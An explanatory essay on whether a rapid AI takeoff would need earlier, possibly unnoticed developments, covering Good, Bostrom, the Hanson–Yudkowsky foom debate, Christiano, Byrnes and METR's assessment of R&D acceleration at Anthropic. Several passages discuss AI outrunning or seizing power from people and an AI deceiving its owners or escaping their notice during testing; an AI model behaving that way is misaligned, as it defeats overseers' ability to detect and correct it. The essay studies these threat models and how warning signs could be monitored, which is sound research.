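# Whether a self-improving AI system would need earlier unnoticed developments before rapid takeoff

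## What is in dispute, and what counts as an earlier development

An AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some researchers expect AI systems to take over the work of making better AI systems, and think a takeoff could then be fast, meaning that it lasts months or less. They disagree about what would come before it. A fast takeoff might begin in a year that looked ordinary to nearly everyone, or it might need an earlier development. An earlier development is any change that has to come first, such as a breakthrough that other projects missed or a weaker form of the same process. Even a necessary development might happen where few people could see it.

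### Good's argument and Bostrom's crossover

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, traces the idea of rapid takeoff to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought machines would probably soon outstrip us once they could think. The usual source is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

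Good's argument implicitly depends on repetition, as the philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each machine designs another that is better than itself at designing machines. The definition doesn't guarantee that the gains stay large from one round to the next. The argument also doesn't settle what happens before the first round, since it starts from a machine that already outperforms everybody at everything.

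Good described a long and rather public run-up to the ultraintelligent machine. The machine would not be on the drawing board, Good wrote, until "many people have talked big, and others have built small". Until then, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working in very close partnership, and by 1980 or so such feats would probably attract large grants. But Good also thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, in which case the last step would require only more funding.

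The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more exact form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. The crossover is the point after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Past that point, a smarter system puts in more effort, which makes it smarter still, so growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises to match.

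The notes illustrate this with Google. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its own staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching the web, or 0.5% of their working time, so the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is real but far too small to matter. If Google also drove its employees' cars, planned their meals and organized their thoughts, and made all of that 10% better at once, they might become nearly 10% more productive, and the company would be near its crossover.

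Much of the dispute is about how far human-level AI is from the crossover. A system as able as one human researcher adds little to a field of thousands, unless it is cheap to copy or very fast. Bostrom expected the gap to close within years at most, partly because human-level AI would attract money and people. *Superintelligence 6* identifies this gap as the most controversial part of the argument, which requires either that progress is already explosive before the crossover or that the crossover is close to human level.

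Recursive self-improvement is the wider process, in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. Ord applies the term whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the loop fizzles out or explodes. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes a similar continuum that the engineer Eric Drexler has argued for, ranging from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving itself with almost no outside help. Recursive self-improvement has already begun under this broad definition. Ord's minor examples include using AI to find better methods for training neural networks, in 2016, and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, in 2022. People dispute how strong the loop will get and how quickly.

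In a recent version of the argument, the research organization Forethought asks whether AI could set off a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress through better software alone, on a fixed stock of computers. Forethought says the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months. It also names two obstacles. Fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could itself take months.

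### Fast without a jump

Writers on this subject have used "fast", "hard", "sudden" and "discontinuous" almost interchangeably, which causes much of the confusion. Bostrom measured takeoff by the time from human-level AI to radical superintelligence. He counted minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. A four-month takeoff is moderate on that scale, but a legislature would probably find it fast, so "months or less" is a more useful threshold for a question about warning. Other writers look at how quickly the world economy speeds up, or at whether one project gets far ahead of the rest.

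AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) defines a discontinuity as a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate on some particular measure. Its example is computer chess, where the best rating in 2007 rose above its trend by an amount that would have taken a bit over five years at the earlier pace. The size of a discontinuity therefore depends on which measure is chosen and how the old trend is extended, and both choices take judgment.

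Growth can be fast without a discontinuity. In a hypothetical example, an AI system's capability starts at 1 and improves at a rate proportional to the square of its capability, because a better system does more of the research and does it better. If the first doubling takes 24 months, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Month | Capability | Time taken by the latest doubling |
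|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 24 | 2 | 24 months |
| 36 | 4 | 12 months |
| 42 | 8 | 6 months |
| 45 | 16 | 3 months |
| 46.5 | 32 | 6 weeks |
| 47.25 | 64 | 3 weeks |

Say that human level is 8 and that 1,024 is far beyond it. The system passes the first mark at month 42 and the second just before month 48, so the takeoff lasts a little under six months. Yet nothing special happens at month 42. Capability rises by about 17% in the month before it and by 20% in the month after. (The formula gives an infinite value at month 48. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity; the model would stop fitting at some earlier point.)

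In a different history, capability doubles every 24 months, without speeding up, until one new idea multiplies it by 32 overnight. That single advance equals five doublings, or ten years of progress at the old rate. It is a discontinuity, and nothing in the earlier curve indicated that it was coming.

The two histories can be hard to tell apart while they are happening. A forecaster who assumed that every doubling would take as long as the first one in the table would expect capability to reach 16 at month 96. It reaches 16 at month 45, more than four years earlier, though no single step is large. AI Impacts says more generally that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, but could look much like one to people living through it.

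A smooth takeoff could still come early and move quickly. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively suggests that smooth takeoffs would take less calendar time on average than sharp ones, because AI would be helping to build AI throughout. In a sharp takeoff, nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end.

### What might have to come first

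Arguments about the run-up to a fast takeoff have involved three different things: a large innovation that one project has and the others missed, self-improving systems weaker than the one that takes off, and a speed-up of research inside a company before outsiders see it. These can overlap, since weaker self-improving systems might well cause the speed-up, and one of them might find the innovation. But the evidence for each is different, and for each we can ask whether it must exist, whether anyone could detect it, and, if so, whether the developer, an outside evaluator with access to the developer's data, or the public could do so.

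The missed innovation matters most to people who imagine one project outrunning the world. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that a project could do this only if it had first made such an innovation. If many companies speed up together, none of them needs an innovation the others missed. The innovation might also have been made already. AI Impacts notes that the view that intelligence rests on one simple method leads to two different predictions. If nobody has the method yet, finding it might bring a leap. If researchers already have it and lack only enough hardware, the decisive discovery has already been made, and was possibly published without being recognized. The owners of a new innovation would have the first test results, while competitors might see a startling product without learning what made it possible.

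Whether weaker self-improving systems must come first depends on whether the ability to improve AI develops gradually. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects that it will, with visible effects on the world before the largest ones. The alternative is that the ability has little effect below some threshold, just as a pile of uranium slightly too small for a chain reaction does next to nothing. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains these debates, a sudden takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of sudden takeoff, now thinks that ordinary work by human researchers may produce large enough leaps before self-improvement gets going. In that case, weaker self-improvers need not appear. If they do appear, they may still go unnoticed. Google's loop in the example above exists, but no one could find a 0.05% effect in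 the company's output.

Of the three, a speed-up inside a company is the most likely to be known to some observers before others, because the developer holds the data. In November 2026 METR, an independent non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and assesses AI companies, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had let METR see a good deal of internal material, which METR examined over the summer and autumn. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, puts the length of the examination at 11 weeks. The public learned the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, when METR released its analysis and AP (2026) reported it. Readers could not check the main support for that finding, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence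 METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

Access to the redacted evidence does not settle the matter either. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had by then crossed its own early-warning threshold. Part of the difficulty is knowing what to look for, since an observer who waits for AI research to be fully automated will not count anything short of that as a sign. In May 2026, METR had objected that the argument in Anthropic's previous risk report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

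### Whether one can wait for a sign

The practical question is whether governments and companies can hold back their strongest measures until they have evidence that a fast takeoff is near. Waiting would work if some earlier development had to happen first, if it were visible to people with the power to act, and if enough warning time remained. Warning time runs from the first detectable sign of AI-driven acceleration to the point where progress is too fast to respond to.

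Whether a development counts as unnoticed depends on who is looking. In the invented example, a developer could notice at month 36 that the second doubling had taken half as long as the first. If responses stop working once a doubling takes only a month, which happens at month 46, the developer has ten months of warning. If the public hears of the same acceleration six months after the developer does, at month 42, it has four months.

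Bostrom thought a takeoff over decades would be reasonably safe because, according to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, humanity would have time to coordinate and to work out how to make AI do what people intend. If takeoff took only months, those preparations would already have to be in place. Developers now rely to some extent on warning signs. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that they have named the acceleration of AI research as a key capability to monitor, because in some economic models it would compress many years of progress into months.

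People who notice early signs of takeoff may not act on them. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* cites an essay which argues that there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. The essay's concern is that even if people see warning signs, they will not act without an alarm that makes it socially acceptable to do so. Acting on early signs also carries a risk. Feedback loops that speed research up for a while and then stall would produce the same signs, so a government that halted research at the first of them might give up a great deal to prevent something that was never going to happen.

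Possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement differ in how much they depend on detecting a sign of acceleration. Ord lists several, including careful monitoring, a limit on how much capabilities may rise per month, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on certain approaches. A monthly limit depends on accurate monthly measurements, which have to cover models that the developer has not released. A ban on an approach can take effect before anyone has measured an acceleration, though enforcing it still requires a way to tell whether a developer is using that approach.

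## Hanson's argument that one project would first need a large innovation others had missed

Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that one AI project could overtake the rest of the world only if it first found a large innovation that everybody else had missed. He developed the argument in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. They called the disputed event "foom". Hanson also calls it a "local explosion", in which one small project goes from weak to more powerful than the rest of the world combined, while everybody else improves much less.

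Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks investors for millions to develop a set of tools in private. People would use these tools to improve other tools in the set, so that the whole set improved together in a burst, as occasionally happens. UberTool would keep the best tools for its own toolmakers and stay private until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to give this plan even a tiny chance of success. Such bursts usually run out quickly, and no more than three in all of history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

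The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make tools that would help in making better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start on a very powerful technology and was already working on using its tools to build better ones, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have made much difference, because such tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

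### The argument in steps

Hanson restated the argument in 2014 in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and in 2017 he described what a typical local explosion would involve. The rough summary below combines these accounts.

1. The project starts with a tiny share of the world's resources and abilities.
2. To overtake everyone else within hours to months, it must become far better than all of them together at improving its own system, or at taking resources from others.
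3. The rest of the world is already innovating as well as it can. If better software makes it easier to write better software, that helps the rest of the world too.
4. So the project needs an advantage that others lack. Either it finds a big innovation in the architecture of its system, which quickly leads to several more, or its system crosses a threshold beyond which ability rises out of proportion to size.
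5. The advantage must be large, must apply to a wide range of tasks, and must stay inside the project until the others can no longer catch up.
6. Advantages like that are very rare, and the project's owners would probably notice what was happening.

Hanson concludes that a local explosion is possible but very unlikely.

Much of Hanson's argument depends on the claim that feedback helps everyone. He grants that feedback of the kind Bostrom described may exist. But if it works nearly as well for the project's competitors, they speed up too, and the project gains little on them. The project could hide its discoveries so that nobody else can build on them, but it would then have less to sell and less money to grow with.

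If Hanson is right, a local explosion would first require an innovation that others had missed. That innovation would give observers little warning, because the scenario only works if competitors fail to recognize it. If they recognized it, they would copy it and the project would lose its lead.

### Why Hanson thinks such an innovation unlikely

Hanson thinks a brain or a computer performs a task by combining many modules, each good at something fairly specific, and that "intelligence" is a name for doing well on average over many tasks. On this view, a system that innovates well in many fields would need better versions of thousands of modules, which is more than a small team can produce. Hanson compares the belief that a small team could do it to the view of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and involves iron and coal. This person might picture a single blacksmith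 forging an industry.

In the debate, this became a question about architecture and content. Hanson used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small modular ones. If AI systems improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers share much of it, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one company getting far ahead. Hanson had been an AI researcher for nine years and had never seen a choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

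Hanson also tried to work out how many architectural discoveries an explosion would take. Twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and so helping the project find the next, would together multiply its power by about a million. Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough, because growing from less powerful than one human to more powerful than the whole world would take over twenty orders of magnitude, or more than sixty doublings. Yudkowsky answered that ordinary development might first take years to bring the AI to a critical point, and that getting from there to molecular nanotechnology would take perhaps two to six orders of magnitude, with more to follow. That is about 7 to 20 doublings, so Hanson's twenty insights would be enough for that stretch. So they disagreed partly about how much a system had to improve itself before it had, in effect, won.

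Hanson draws on innovation in general for evidence that big insights are rare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he argued that most progress is not "lumpy", meaning that it doesn't come in large chunks. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. Even a big idea usually needs many small ones to make it work. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, was a lump, but thought it was in line with the previous seventy years of computing.

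How much warning people get before human-level AI depends on how lumpy progress is. Hanson told AI Impacts that if human-level AI will arrive all at once, after an average wait of two hundred years, there is a half-percent chance that it arrives next year, however little progress anyone can see. That would be a good case for preparing now. If it instead needs many small advances, people can watch these accumulate and prepare later. Hanson took the second view and put human-level AI at least a century away. Progress since then has made that guess look far too long, but progress can be quick without being lumpy. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson pointed out that even periods of unusually rapid progress, such as the industrial revolution, have rarely depended on a single breakthrough.

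Hanson's doubts about runaway feedback come from economics. According to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson said that economic models sometimes contain quantities that could in theory drive each other to very rapid growth, but that this rarely happens in practice. He explained why in his debate with Yudkowsky. Usually dozens of factors grow together, many of them helping one another, and total growth is still steadily exponential. A model that includes only two of these factors and omits diminishing returns can produce a curve that goes to infinity, but a real feedback loop would have to be much stronger than everything that damps it.

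### Multiplying the odds

In his 2023 essay, Hanson puts the probability of the foom scenario at much less than one percent because it requires so many unlikely things at once. Three kinds of development are each rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three properties must be rarer still. Hanson adds that the AI must become an agent with its own goals, that these goals must change radically as it grows, and that its owners must fail to notice, even though they heavily test and monitor a very profitable product.

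An invented example shows how quickly a list like this reduces a probability. Take four conditions: the advance is very large, it is general, it stays secret, and the owners don't notice what it is doing. Give each a 20% chance and suppose that they are independent. The chance of all four is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

or 1 in 625. They are probably not independent, though. An AI with a new ability to improve itself might well make progress that was both sudden and broad, as one reader of Hanson's essay remarked. A project that is finished in three weeks has to keep its secret for only three weeks, and its owners have little time to notice anything. So suppose that a very large advance still has a 20% chance, that such an advance turns out to be general 60% of the time, and that secrecy and the owners' failure to notice then each have an even chance. The result is

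0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03

or 3%. That is almost nineteen times the earlier figure, even though each condition taken alone could still have a probability of 20%. If the four always occurred together, the answer would be 20%.

Hanson's "much less than one percent" is also an estimate for a scenario that requires more than a fast takeoff that surprises the public. The AI's goals must also change, and its owners must miss what is happening. The public could be surprised even if the owners noticed, because they could tell nobody. In the correlated example, dropping the condition about the owners raises the probability to 6%. One can therefore accept every step of Hanson's reasoning and still think that a takeoff with no public warning is several times likelier than the full scenario.

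### A compact core

In the debate, Yudkowsky argued that intelligence is not a collection of modules but depends mostly on architecture, which in turn depends mostly on deep insights. A chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees together can't think as well as one human, so something besides the amount of brain must matter. Human neurons also run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and evolution, which designs blindly, has left many visible flaws in human reasoning. Yudkowsky thought that correcting such flaws would take an AI well past human level before returns began to diminish.

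This view offers an answer to the UberTool comparison. Engelbart's team improved its tools, but not the brains that designed them. Writing and science changed how people use their brains, and Yudkowsky thinks they shaped history, but neither changed the brain's design. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be improving the system that makes the improvements. A weak AI would fail at this, as a chimpanzee would if it tried to rewrite its own brain, but above a certain level of ability, each improvement would help the AI make further ones.

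Hanson's argument leaves room for a threshold like this as an alternative to a missed innovation, and an earlier development would then be harder to find. A project might cross the threshold with one more ordinary improvement because it was already slightly ahead of the others. In that case, nobody would have missed anything large, and the last step before the takeoff might look much like the one before it.

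Hanson replied that evolution's clumsiness shows that large architectural improvements exist, but not how quickly anyone could find a series of them. A person can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. This seems right, because we can learn from comparing brains how much room there is above human level, but very little about the size of the steps on the way up. Hanson's evidence from locomotives and citation counts is also limited, because it covers innovation by people, while Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens when the innovator can be redesigned.

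A simpler argument for a leap is that there is one algorithm for intelligence, and whoever finds it first will pull far ahead of everyone else. This works only if the algorithm has not already been found. AI Impacts has found no convincing argument that large discontinuities are more likely in AI than in technology generally, where they are extremely rare, although it considers the question open. A single method may also start out weak. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) dates neural networks to the 1950s, networks with several layers to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010. If neural networks are the one algorithm, they were publicly known for about half a century before they seemed to be it.

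### Byrnes and the undiscovered paradigm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, thinks the decisive method is still missing. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects a small group to find a new kind of AI that learns roughly as the brain does. On this view, large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, are the wrong sort of algorithm for going far beyond human ability. He guesses that the new kind could go from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman after 0 to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress based on LLMs, the same advance takes millions of person-years.

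The main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Byrnes takes it to be a more or less uniform learning algorithm, made of about a hundred million similar units, which starts with no knowledge. Its design has to fit in the genome, which is rather small. Yet humans used this one design, unmodified, to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm exists that AI researchers haven't found.

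Byrnes argues that nobody would notice a brain-like system approaching superhuman ability. LLMs learn mainly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early, so their progress has been public. A brain-like system couldn't acquire human knowledge that way. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. A brain-like system that was still below human level would do nothing that LLMs didn't already do better, so it would attract little attention or money. Byrnes therefore expects the final stage to take between zero and two years. At the short end, a single training run would take the system from irrelevant to superhuman within about a week.

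Paul Christiano's followers would object that the advantages of machines, such as speed and easy copying, can make up for other defects well before human level, which spreads the gains over a longer period. Byrnes answers in *Foom & Doom 1* that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the new systems do impressive things but keeps them below superhuman ability, even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can find no plausible candidate. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, recalcitrance would be low over the whole range, so takeoff would be fast even without recursive self-improvement or an increase in the effort going into AI.

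Byrnes thus proposes what Hanson said a local explosion would need, a large and general innovation that others have missed. The rarity of such innovations remains a problem for this argument. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs seldom arrive years after they become possible, and offers only a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Readers of *Foom and Doom 1* on the forum LessWrong raised other objections. One noted that several alternatives to the transformer, the design on which LLMs are based, have matched it without doing much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another answered that these alternatives might all share a limit of the general approach. A third complained that Byrnes had mixed fairly uncontroversial claims, such as that AI is far from the limits of efficiency, with controversial ones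 that rest only on intuition. The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is one of these controversial claims. The cortex shows that the algorithm exists, but because evolution had no time limit, its success does not indicate how long a research team will spend on the details.

In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau" because LLMs had kept improving, and he admitted some surprise at what they could do. He still thought they struggled more the further they went beyond what humans had already explored.

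If a better paradigm exists, LLMs may well help to find it. Byrnes considered this and expected them to remain ordinary research aids, like a search engine. If they become more than that, research would probably speed up before the discovery, by an amount companies could measure, and the companies with the best LLMs would be better placed to make the discovery than an obscure group.

Under Byrnes's assumptions, most of the usual ways of watching for a takeoff would fail. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system, so a government would learn little by monitoring every large data center. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could train one. The crucial research might be public, but almost nobody would know which paper was decisive. Byrnes thinks the people doing this research are publishing papers about toy models and sharing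 their code.

### Whether the owners would notice

Hanson relies on owners as a further safeguard. According to his Quillette essay, the companies and other institutions that supply AI usually test and monitor it in great detail, because testing is cheap and they are liable for any damage and embarrassment. Hanson also objects that some critics argue in a circle. They say that a superintelligent AI could deceive its owners, but the AI becomes superintelligent only at the end of the intelligence explosion, so its intelligence can't explain why the owners overlooked the early stages.

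Critics reply that owners can overlook the early stages without being deceived. Developers don't know what a new model will be able to do before they train it, and often don't know for some time afterwards. Serious faults have gone unnoticed for years even in ordinary software, which is far easier to inspect. Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library that much of the internet relied on, went undiscovered for about two years, and Log4Shell, a flaw in another widely used component, for about seven. Hanson answered that businesses track their revenue closely and would soon investigate if customers became unhappy. But that works only for a product that is on sale and failing. In Byrnes's scenario, the takeoff happens while the developers are still testing, before there is a product. A system that keeps learning may also fail a test and work out the answer later, so a poor score would be weak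 evidence that it was safe.

Owners would probably notice a large rise in ability if they were measuring it, but they might not understand what it meant or stop the project. Even if they did understand, the public might learn of it much later. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that a foom could take two years without affecting the core argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. On Hanson's assumption, the developer would have up to two years of warning and the public would have one, while on Yudkowsky's the public would have none.

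### When the project is a leading lab

Hanson's argument starts from a small team, but the companies now leading AI development are no longer small relative to the field. A project with a share *s* of the world's AI research effort must be (1 − *s*)/*s* times as productive per unit of effort as everyone else just to match their combined output, so a larger share reduces the advantage it needs. The shares below are illustrative.

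| Share of world AI research effort | Productivity needed to match the rest | Insights needed if each doubles productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 times | about 17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 times | about 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 times | a little over 3 |
| 1 in 4 | 3 times | between 1 and 2 |

The premise of tiny resources doesn't apply to a large lab, which removes most of the need for one enormous innovation. A lab with a tenth of the world's AI research effort might reach the required multiple through many modest improvements, none of which would surprise a competitor. It would still be far from Hanson's full scenario, because overpowering the world economy takes much more than matching the rest of AI research. We also can't infer how close any company is to such a multiple from the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and its competitors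 may have sped up as well.

Hanson's point about feedback applies whether the leading lab's advantage comes from one big idea or a hundred small ones. If competitors have AI that is nearly as good, their researchers become more productive too, and the leader's relative advantage stays the same. The leading lab therefore still has to keep some of its ideas from them. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that keep competitors close, including information leaks, shared technical standards and firms' dependence on one another for inputs. Leaks probably matter less when a lead consists of many small improvements, because a competitor who learns one of them gains only a little.

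Secrecy has also become easier than Hanson supposed. The project in the 2014 argument had to choose between hiding its innovations and earning money from them. A large lab can do both by selling one model while its own researchers use a better, unreleased one. Somebody inside a large lab is more likely to notice an acceleration, since more people are running tests, but they may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

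Several labs might also take off together. Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2008 that it was much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't outrun each other than that AIs as a group wouldn't outrun humans. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* similarly objects that Christiano and many others expect no big lumps in progress but still fear that AIs will seize power. Hanson's argument was never meant to rule out fast progress across a whole industry. In 2017 he wrote that someone could expect a world of smart machines to innovate much faster than ours without having reason to believe in a local explosion.

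## Whether weaker self-improving systems must come first and be seen

A whole industry could speed up without any one company finding something the others missed. Paul Christiano expects takeoff to happen roughly this way, after a long series of weaker systems. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something, so somebody will build that version first. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before AI that is excellent at it. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the economy and give its owner great military power. Investors would also have a motive to pay for the weaker version, because if a sum of money could train an AI able to take over the world, half that sum would probably have trained a very profitable one six months earlier.

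In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on this essay and then argued about it with Christiano. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky accepts that one can always find some precursor by looking back over a technology's history. But he denies that the precursor must appear long beforehand, do anything notable, or look like a precursor at the time.

Christiano's argument implies that there will be a warning only if a weaker self-improving system exists, it has effects, somebody can measure them, and people interpret them correctly. Only the first of these conditions is close to logically necessary.

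### How fast AI would be when it took over the work

Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it can improve AI about as fast as they can. He asked Yudkowsky why this would instead happen when AI could double its capability in ten seconds and humans needed a year. He argues that if some system could take off in a day, a system years earlier could have taken off in a month, and so would have done so first.

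Suppose that people working alone double AI capability every 12 months. AI working alone would at first need 96 months to double it, but that time halves every year. People and AI work at the same time, and their rates of progress are added together.

| Year | Doubling time, AI alone | Doubling time, people and AI together | Pace compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 months | 10.7 months | 1.1 times |
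| 1 | 48 months | 9.6 months | 1.25 times |
| 2 | 24 months | 8 months | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 12 months | 6 months | 2 times |
| 4 | 6 months | 4 months | 3 times |
| 5 | 3 months | 2.4 months | 5 times |

AI overtakes people in year 3, when research is already twice as fast as before. If the first detectable sign is research at 1.5 times its old pace, and responses stop working once a doubling takes three months, the warning time is about two and a half years.

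This result depends on the assumption that AI's own doubling time halves once a year. If it halved once a week, it would fall from 96 months to 12 in three weeks, and almost nobody would see the stages in between. Christiano expects the slower version because people do most of the work of improving AI until it overtakes them, so AI should get better at research at about the pace people had already set. That seems right if ordinary progress improves AI's research ability fairly evenly, but not if a small amount of progress takes AI from useless to excellent.

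Christiano allowed for exceptions. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then one day started using it. His view would also move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Someone would notice either change, because whoever lifted the restriction would know about it and a tenfold rise in spending would be hard to hide from suppliers.

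Yudkowsky doubted that AI research has a single speed that could be compared with anything, and asked what the graph's vertical axis would be. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve when spending stays fixed. Earlier in the exchange, Yudkowsky had asked whether slow journal editors could keep the field from ever doubling its pace and so rule out a foom. Christiano answered that he meant the output of the whole field, including its real bottlenecks. If a bottleneck kept that output from ever doubling, he would have been wrong.

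### Whether other work would go first

Christiano also expects AI to become superhuman at many other tasks before it becomes superhuman at AI research. In 2022 he pointed out that improving AI is just one of the things people do, and that AI will surpass them at different tasks at different times. He guessed that AI would already be superhuman at 15% to 60% of tasks by the time it was superhuman at AI research, a range he made up and gave even odds of being right. Research has many parts, and people would go on contributing to some of them after AI had taken over others, which would spread the acceleration over years and give the public plenty to notice.

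Yudkowsky used to argue that people are unusually bad at programming for their level of intelligence because no part of the brain is devoted to it. That would make it easy for AI to surpass people at programming. Christiano replied that the AI systems that write code learned to do it much as people do, with similar tools, and were approaching human level at programming at about the same time as at other tasks.

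The order in which AI becomes good at different kinds of work is an empirical question, and developers partly control that order. A company that wants faster research can train its systems for research first. AI might then be furthest ahead in the work that outsiders see least, even though nothing about AI research makes it especially easy to automate.

### A precursor can be an hour old

If AI systems' ability at AI research rises continuously, they must be mediocre at it before they are excellent. This part of Christiano's argument is nearly a matter of logic, but it sets no lower limit on how long the mediocre stage lasts. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical. He thinks mediocre self-improvers might precede excellent ones by a month or an hour, and that the difference would hardly matter because people are so unprepared.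 In his view, Christiano assumes without saying so that "before" means five years before, though five days would satisfy the argument equally well.

Developers also train models in separate runs, and a single run can greatly increase a model's capabilities. A model can become a mediocre researcher partway through a run and improve beyond that before anyone tests its research ability.

Christiano answered that everything depends on whether people build the first version before or after it would be a really big deal, and that they generally build it somewhat before. He and Yudkowsky discussed Codex, then a new code-writing model from OpenAI. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a radically better demonstration than anything earlier but still not useful. He expected a series of slightly less poor coding assistants that would speed up programming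 very significantly before the end.

Systems that help to make better systems now exist, and they arrived before any takeoff, as Christiano expected. Interconnects' 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement* reports that AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs, and argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to fast takeoff. Whether these early systems guarantee more years of warning is a separate question. Yudkowsky had asked, with some sarcasm, whether a foom was now permitted because a model could write an asteroids game. Christiano said no, because he had meant an AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at further progress, and a demonstration doesn't do that.

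### From existing to having effects

Much of Yudkowsky's commentary argues against the idea that a system with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He notes that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The same could happen in AI, where some systems hardly work until the team learns about a particular training technique, and then work well. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but not to the best projects in the field, which have already made the easy improvements.

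Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement is especially likely to behave this way, and compares it to a chain reaction. Let *k* be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible without human help. If *k* is below 1, a single improvement made by people leads in the end to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

improvements, counting the original. At *k* = 0.999 the total is 1,000 and the process dies out. At *k* = 1.001 it never stops. Yudkowsky concludes that a tiny change in the system can make an enormous difference to what it does.

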